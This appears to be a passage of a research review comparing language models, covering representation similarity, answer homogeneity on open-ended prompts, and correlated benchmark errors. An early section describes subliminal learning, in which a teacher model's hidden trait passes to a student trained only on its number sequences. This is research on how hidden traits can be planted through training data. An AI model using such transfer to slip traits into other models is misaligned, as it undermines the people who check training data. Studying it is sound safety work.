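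The failed conversion to Google's model, whose encoder reads text in both directions, suggests that architecture matters. Architecture less clearly explains the failures with Mistral-7B, since all three models in the table read text in one direction only. Differences in size, post-training or the best layer for the insertion could also be responsible. In this experiment, a good match between two models' vectors was not enough to predict an effect on what the receiving model wrote.

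### Hidden traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, reveals a difference between models that similarity scores miss. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. After training, the student names owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the preference passed to students built on the teacher's base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

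The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student model from the same base model, trained on those answers, improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the owl effect by a direction in the model's vectors. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's vectors in this direction, which makes owls more likely and, as a side effect, some numbers slightly more likely. A student with the same base can reproduce those numbers by shifting its own vectors the same way, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a model from another laboratory, a different direction, unrelated to owls, produces those numbers. In line with this, Blank and colleagues found that a trait's direction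 in one model helped most reliably to predict text from that same model. Directions from OLMo, an open model, made number sequences from Qwen harder to predict.

Later work shows that the barrier between models is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia language models and varied what the teacher and student had in common.

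| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A student model trained on numbers sampled from a teacher can become more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. This happened even between models with different starting weights and data order, but the effect was usually tiny. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, those that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities included ones for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, though some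 still passed between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to depend on words whose meaning they share.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between two companies' models. The researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. Part of this gap may arise because Llama learns such traits poorly. Nief, Fu and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They consider the whole effect a fragile product of training only a small set of added weights, although Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

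Despite these doubts, the gap is evidence of a lasting difference between separately trained models. Qwen and Llama have both learned from enormous amounts of text and probably both place "owl" near "hawk", but they have not learned the same accidental links between animals and numbers. Copies of one model share all such links. If an irrelevant detail in the chemists' notes pushes one copy towards "cracking", it will tend to push the other nine the same way, while another laboratory's model may not react to it. This is a reason to expect some of the different models' errors to be independent, but it doesn't show how many, and accidental links are an unlikely source of good ideas.

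### How much representations reveal about cognitive diversity

These experiments don't rule out a tendency for models with similar representations to answer alike. A proper test would rank many pairs of models by the similarity of their representations and check whether the closer pairs also share more answers and errors, after allowing for differences in ability. Until someone establishes this link, a similarity score is weak evidence of whether ten models will propose the same mechanism for the battery or different ones.

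Researchers can safely infer some limits on models' answers from what their representations leave out. If two inputs produce identical vectors throughout a layer, the later layers can't tell them apart. Suppose all ten models represent two electrolytes identically, although only one of the electrolytes attacks the cathode. None of the models can give the right answer for both, however differently they process the vectors afterwards. The models of matter that left out the same important features of unfamiliar molecules came close to this. An overall similarity score can't reveal a shared omission, because it averages over many distinctions that the models do represent. Researchers have to test for the particular distinction that matters, and for closed models, outsiders can do that only by comparing answers.

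## Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Open-ended prompts are useful for comparing models because they have many good answers. If ten models all propose the same slogan for a café, it can't be because that slogan is the only correct answer.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence of such agreement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to select those with more than one good answer. The resulting collection, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 prompts, of which more than half ask for creative content and 15% ask for ideas. The main experiments used 100 prompts that people had confirmed to be open-ended.

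Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each of the 25 answered every prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. With that top-p setting, the model picks each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 90% of the probability, so the answers varied a little less than they would have if the models had sampled from all tokens.

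An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each answer into a vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Intra-model repetition is the similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt, so it also indicates how similar the answers from several copies of that model would be. Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers for each model and prompt, and the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs from the whole pool, nearly all of them answers to different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and a temperature of 2, 61% still scored above 0.8.

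Inter-model homogeneity, the similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt, averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues consider this the more worrying result because it suggests that combining models may not produce real variety. But their figures show that answers from the same model resemble one another more than answers from different models do. The average similarity within a model is about 0.86, estimated from the midpoint of each range in their results.

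The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a phone case. Two Qwen models also produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but they come from the same laboratory, so the match isn't evidence that models from separate laboratories converge.

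The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers on two axes and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

### How varied people's answers are

Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Wenger and Kenett (2025) had already compared models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different maker, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

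Each participant's whole list of answers became one vector, and the distance between two lists was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. A higher average distance means more variety.

| Test | Task | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | Start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.534 | 0.835 |
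| Divergent Association | List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. A user who saw only one model's list would therefore have no reason to suspect that the other models' lists were so similar.

The format of the answers may explain part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for the objects, the difference between people and models fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Some of the people might also have used chatbots, which would make their answers more alike. But earlier studies, which tested people in person before chatbots were common, found broadly similar results.

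Wenger and Kenett also tested whether using models from different makers increased variety. On the Alternative Uses test, the average distance was 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models and 0.445 among unrelated models, so using different makers added almost no variety. However, the Llama models differed in size and version, and with so few models, the test could have missed a modest difference.

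Copies of the same model can give very repetitive answers when asked for unrelated words. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*).

The human comparison, which also appeared in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), is the best available evidence that models are less varied than people, but it can't show how varied people's answers would be on the Infinity-Chat prompts or the chemists' question about the battery. Any unusual answer does well when the task is to list uses for a fork, but an explanation of a failing battery also has to be plausible, which would narrow people's answers too.

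### What the reanalysis refuted

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the baseline that makes similarity scores of 0.8 look high. Two answers to the same prompt normally share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatbot's tone. Answers to different prompts share much less, so almost any sensible answers to one prompt would look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that use different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief.

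Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline from the answers of 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. To find pairs of answers with different ideas, they used a clustering program to group the answers to 50 prompts by their vectors. They also had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by core idea, using only the text. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 with the clustering program and 0.70 with Claude's labels.

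| Answers compared | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 |
| Same prompt, one model | about 0.86 |

The scores between different models and within a single model come from the 25 models in the original study, so they are only roughly comparable with the other scores. Even so, much of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity between any two answers to the same prompt.

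Some excess similarity remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. The 61.2% comes from their min-p test of repeated answers from single models, so the remaining excess is evidence that individual models repeat themselves. It doesn't show how much of the similarity between different models remains. Average similarity between models ranges from about the level of pairs with different ideas to roughly 0.1 above it. The stricter baseline therefore weakens the evidence for similarity between models more than the evidence for repetition within a single model.

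The stricter baseline may be too high because it comes from answers that models wrote. Any writing style that all models share therefore raises the baseline instead of counting as convergence. Answers written by people could show how large this effect is. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

New data from Schaeffer and colleagues contradicted the claim that time metaphors form two clusters. A plot on two axes captured only 25–41% of the variation among answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model. A standard clustering method applied to the full vectors found 22 to 41 clusters for each of twelve topics. Other methods found fewer, but still more than two.

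The 750 answers came from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clusters of vectors don't necessarily correspond to ideas, so Claude Fable 5 also recorded what each answer compared time to.

| Time compared to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Each of 32 others | 4.1% or less |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. In the original models' answers, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%. The weaver and related images appeared in only 3.3% of them, less often than the thief, at 4.5%. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second main cluster.

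This refutes the description of the answers but leaves the underlying concern about concentration standing. An effective number makes this clear. It is the number of equally common metaphors that would provide the same variety as the actual mixture:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use metaphor i. Two equally common metaphors give an effective number of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.4 because the rare metaphor adds little. For the 617 answers that each used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, slightly less varied than an even split between two metaphors.

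The topic of time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it had the least variety within models of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. But the other topics, including love, travel and the internet, did not produce a wide range of ideas either. The most common idea for a topic accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that Claude could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

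The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If all models gave the same mix of answers, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to the result expected if each model had its own distinctive answer, in which case the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody has measured how many of 25 diverse writers would account for their 50 most similar answers.

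Schaeffer and colleagues' results don't show whether different models would give more varied answers than copies of one model, which is the question that matters most for choosing a team. Suppose 80% of all answers compare time to a river. This could happen because every model does so 80% of the time, in which case ten copies of one model would offer as much variety as ten different models. It could also happen because four in five models always use the river and the rest never do, in which case different models would offer some variety and copies would offer none. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has the same rare metaphors, although they found that the rare ones came largely from five models that often list several options.

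Jiang and colleagues have since softened their account. Their paper now describes the two clusters as visually prominent regions of the plot, and the random pairs as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues still found repetition in the newer models they tested, where the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

### Similar meaning, different wording

Embedding similarity gives each pair of answers a single score, which doesn't show how they are alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. The researchers first compared these measures with people's ratings of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning, while a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding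 similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of similarity in form. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

Qiu and colleagues then tested 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, with at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. They removed instructions about style from the prompts, since a request for bullet points would make any answers look alike. For every measure, they calculated three average distances:

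- D_intra, between one model's answers to the same prompt;
- D_inter, between different models' answers to the same prompt;
- D_random, between random answers from the whole collection.

From these they calculated a normalized inter-model similarity, N:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if different models' answers are as close together as one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers. For embeddings, D_random was 0.895, D_inter was 0.176 and D_intra was 0.101. N is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905 using the unrounded distances.

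| What the measure compares | N |
|---|---|
| Whole answers, by embedding | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Short sequences of words in common (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

Different models' answers were much more alike in meaning than in wording, and they differed most in how they began and ended. This fits Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that a classifier can identify a model from its vocabulary. If the chemists ask models from ten laboratories about the battery, the answers will probably vary more in phrasing than in substance.

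However, N can make different models look closer to copies than they are. D_random comes mostly from answers to unrelated prompts, the same undemanding comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and it is so large that it dominates both the numerator and the denominator. With a reference distance of 0.25 instead of 0.895, N for embeddings would be only 0.50. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures. The original distances are better for judging whether the models behave like copies or like different models. Measured by embedding, different models' answers were 74% farther apart than one model's repeated answers.

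For embeddings, that distance can be split exactly into variety that copies already provide and variety that comes from using different models. If all vectors have length 1, the average distance between answers from models A and B is

D(A, B) = ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] + ½ |a − b|²

D(A, A) and D(B, B) are the average distances between each model's own answers, and a and b are the averages of the two models' answer vectors. The term in square brackets measures how much each model's own answers vary, and |a − b|² measures how far apart the two models' average answers are.

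In the data from Qiu and colleagues, the average distance between models is 0.176. Variation within models accounts for 0.101 of this, and differences between their typical answers account for the other 0.075. Copies of a single model therefore provide more than half of the variety that different models show on this measure. Using different models adds the rest, which is a benefit, but some of it may come from vocabulary or tone instead of ideas.

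### Change over time

If models are converging, answers from recent models should be more alike than answers from older ones. Patel, Crossman and colleagues tested this in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), using 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine periods and compared each model only with other providers' models from the same period.

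The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of creative uses for objects. It fell less on the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. Some providers had released many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues recalculated the trend 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period. The distance fell in every recalculation on both sets of prompts.

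Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, also found that later models gave answers closer to those of models in other families. They tested 32 models from six families on 10,000 prompts, and the trend held with four embedding models. But most of the prompts were test questions with right answers, such as arithmetic and trivia, so some of the convergence may reflect greater accuracy. Including GPT-2, a 2019 model whose answers were far from the other models' answers, probably also made the trend steeper.

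Model families were still recognisable. For 21 of the 32 models, the most similar model belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected by chance.

Qiu and colleagues found a more mixed trend. They compared 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

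| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole answers, by embedding | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Short sequences of words in common (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

These results agree with those of Patel and colleagues on the one measure both groups used, the embedding of the whole answer. Models increasingly gave answers with the same overall meaning, but many details of wording and form became less similar. The models came from different developers and differed in size, so the comparison can't show which changes in design or training were responsible.

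The increase in the sentence-level distance is harder to interpret because that measure is closer to what people mean by similar content. Part of the increase may be due to length, since different models' answers came to differ more in length, and a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one even if both make the same main point. In the chemists' case, two models might both name the electrolyte as the cause while only one also explains how to test for it, which could be useful but would not be another hypothesis.

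Qiu and colleagues also examined how similarity changes during post-training, using OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two series of open models with versions available from each stage. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 0.172 after preference optimization (training on preferences between answers). Reinforcement learning then reduced it only slightly, to 0.164.

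Many of the models' differences in formatting and stock phrases became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the last stage, the models differed even more in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases, but less in how heavily they used lists. Post-training can therefore make two models' content more similar while making their styles easier to tell apart. However, this evidence comes from only one pair of training processes, both developed by the Allen Institute for AI, so the convergence in content may partly reflect shared data and methods.

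### Repetition and range

The finding that models are becoming more repetitive seems to conflict with another large study. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different factual claims a model makes about a topic. The study tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. Each model received 200 different requests for information on every topic, including one for an essay.

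A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers calculated an effective number of claims for each model and topic, using the same formula as for the metaphors. They adjusted for how completely each sample covered the claims a model would make, because a small sample misses more rare claims when a model's answers are more varied.

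The effective number of claims generally rose with newer releases, except in the Qwen family. It averaged 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Models produced a wider range of claims when they received passages from search results. Large models produced a narrower range than small ones.

Both findings can be true because the studies varied different things. Qiu and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly, while Wright and colleagues sent 200 different prompts. A model might write nearly the same essay on the Berlin Wall every time but include other facts when someone asks for a timeline. Newer models could therefore include more facts across different prompts while varying less in their answers to any one prompt. For the chemists, this means ten copies given the same question may give more repetitive answers than the range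 of the model's knowledge suggests.

A wider range of claims within each model does not show whether different models make the same claims. Two models could each have an effective number of 2,600 and share all of their claims or none of them. Wright and colleagues found one gap that affects models as a group. On country-specific topics, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. Adding more models would recover little of the local knowledge that all of them neglect.

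The growth in repetition may also help explain the shrinking distance between providers. Under the formula for embedding distances, two models' answers get closer if their typical answers converge or if each model's answers vary less. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not separate these causes.

| Embedding distance | Older models | Newer models |
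|---|---|---|
| Among one model's answers | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Between different models' answers | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Gain from using different models | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The newer models' answers are closer together, yet the benefit of replacing copies of one model with different models has grown because the copies have become repetitive even faster. Qiu and colleagues found a related pattern in how common the models' words were. The distance within a model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. Falling distances between providers are therefore not enough to show that different models are losing their advantage over copies. To test that, researchers need repeated answers from each model in every period, preferably sorted by idea, to compare variety within models with variety between them.

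## Shared errors on questions with a right answer

Accurate models often agree because they are right. Since a question usually has many possible wrong answers, matching mistakes are better evidence that models have something else in common, such as the same faulty source. But models that err independently will still make some of the same mistakes by chance.

### What independent errors would look like

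Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 questions (20% of 20%). If each also picks among the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40. The last column shows an invented result in which the models share more errors.

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
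|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| Only one right | 320 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 100 |
| Both wrong, with the same wrong answer | 13 | 60 |
| Same answer overall | 653 | 760 |

The models get the same question wrong 2.5 times as often as independent models would, and when they do, their answers match 60% of the time instead of 33%. As a result, matching wrong answers are more than four times as common, while overall agreement rises only from 65% to 76%.

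The error correlation measures only how often the two models fail together. Here it is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.375, where 0 means independent failures and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. Two models could have a high error correlation but always choose different wrong options, in which case a user who compared their answers would notice every shared failure.

### How often wrong answers match

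Kim and colleagues' study covers more than 350 models. Its two largest collections of answers come from public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that match | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Chance matches are less likely on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.

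Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models contributed to the matching rate, holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points.

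The developer had only a small effect on Helm, which suggests that switching to another company's model does little to avoid a shared wrong answer. This result understates what a team of copies of one model would gain by switching, because the comparison is with a different model from the same company.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of excess in one score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

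CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own probabilities for the options, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. For questions with m options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. In the example of 1,000 questions, if each model is certain of every answer, observed agreement is 0.76, expected agreement is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.31. A score of 0 means no more agreement than between independent models. Using probabilities avoids exaggerating small differences. If one model splits its probability 51–49 between two options and another splits it 49–51, their top answers differ although the models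 barely do.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used, and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger for models tuned to follow instructions. These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both used the same leaderboard's record of model answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions.

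### When every employer uses similar models

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms so similar that they reach the same decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring by having 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of its applicants.

If 20 firms each independently chose a random 25% of applicants to interview, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same model's ratings, they would invite the same people and 75% would get none. When firms used a mixture of models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than independent decisions would. Some of that exclusion may be reasonable, since a few applicants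 may suit none of the jobs.

Accuracy can also matter more than variety. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models.

### Four laboratories' models on research questions

Leaderboard questions resemble exams more than research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead built 1,125 questions around 43 research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, including 20 questions on battery electrolytes. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading 2025 models from four laboratories.

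The four models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the accuracies of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8 across tasks. Correlations were weakest in materials science, though the most correlated pair there still reached 0.88. These figures don't show that the models missed the same questions. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise molecules but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. If the NMR task is harder for all the models, their accuracies will correlate across tasks even when they miss different questions within each task.

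The results for individual questions are stronger evidence. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Even if each model had been right half the time, all four would have been wrong together on only about 1.4 questions on average if their errors were independent.

AI systems also make the same errors on medical cases. In *ClinEdge* (2026), which uses unusual cases from real patients, most of the seven AI systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. For one patient who needed no operation, six systems recommended the same surgery.

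### Hard questions as an alternative explanation

Models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose that both models always answer 600 easy questions correctly and that each has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 400. Each model still scores 80%, and they fail together on 100 questions, the number observed. If three quarters of wrong answers also go to one tempting option, the models will give the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss. Uneven difficulty and tempting options could therefore produce the whole excess.

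The main measures used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues treat all wrong options as equally attractive and do not adjust for the difficulty of individual questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the relationship between similarity and accuracy.

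Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on data from both leaderboards. Garg was also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues. They used a standard model from educational testing:

probability that model j answers item i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues counted each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could also account for wrong answers that models often choose. They then subtracted these predicted probabilities and measured the remaining correlation. It was much smaller than under baselines that ignore item difficulty, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

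This does not establish that the models err independently, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false claim about cathodes, a question about cathodes will look hard, and the baseline will attribute the shared mistake to difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this effect when they analysed OpenAI's models alone and the models appeared unrelated, although they probably share much of their training. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

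In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched developers and model families better than strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some of the dependence between these models' errors is real. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models' errors are independent or so widely shared that the method cannot detect the dependence.

A better test would measure difficulty without using the models under study. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come close to this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better, and used five weaker open models to estimate how hard each judgement was. The average error correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. With three Gemini models included, adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average, from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second dataset, the adjustment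 lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38.

By this test, difficulty explains little of the correlation. However, the errors of the leading and weaker models had a correlation of only 0.07, so the weaker models' errors may be a poor measure of what leading models find hard.

Shared errors in forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, however they arrived at that number. The figures for people also come from earlier research, so differences in the questions could explain part of the gap.

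### Wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. Wrong keys have a larger effect on the comparison as models improve, because better models make fewer real errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and that two models' real errors are unrelated. If each model is really right 80% of the time, they give the same answer on 46% of the questions where both are marked wrong. This rises to 87% if each is really right 95% of the time. Wrong keys could therefore contribute to the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

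MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks behind that finding, contains errors in its answer key, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had inherited them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, show how much faulty questions and grading can affect measured accuracy. Physicists checked answers that benchmarks had marked wrong, then corrected the grading and repaired or removed flawed questions. The table gives accuracy before and after these changes.

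| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 8% → 85% | 13% → 95% | 11% → 88% |
| HLE-Physics | 47% → 76% | 47% → 79% | 41% → 65% |
| CritPt | 29% → 78% | 32% → 88% | 18% → 55% |

Before the audit, three laboratories' models appeared to fail on most of the same PRISM-Physics questions. Most of the faults physicists found in that benchmark came from a grading program that rejected correct answers written in a different form. On the three benchmarks that use public exam and exercise material, physicists attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to the benchmark or the grader. They checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so that proportion doesn't apply to benchmark questions in general.

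A few wrong labels could account for the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found. If 5% of labels were wrong, models making unrelated mistakes on 3% of judgements would appear to be 92% accurate and have an error correlation of 0.59, close to the figures for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges. Hossain and colleagues did change labels at random and found little effect, but they ran this check on the weaker open models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels hardly affect the correlation.

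Other studies suggest that wrong answer keys do not fully explain the shared errors. Panels of experts had to agree that each of Song and colleagues' questions was valid and correct, although this does not rule out difficulty as a cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates. Its audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

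*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models matched the answer key. If mistakes in the answer key caused most of the shared errors, there would probably be more questions on which no model matched it.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and were marked wrong. Two of the six answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The paper attributes the other four to shared conventions or assumptions. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram, which is a less serious mistake than getting the chemistry wrong.

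*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. Questions with scattered answers may be hard, while unanimous wrong answers suggest a shared misconception or an error in the answer key.

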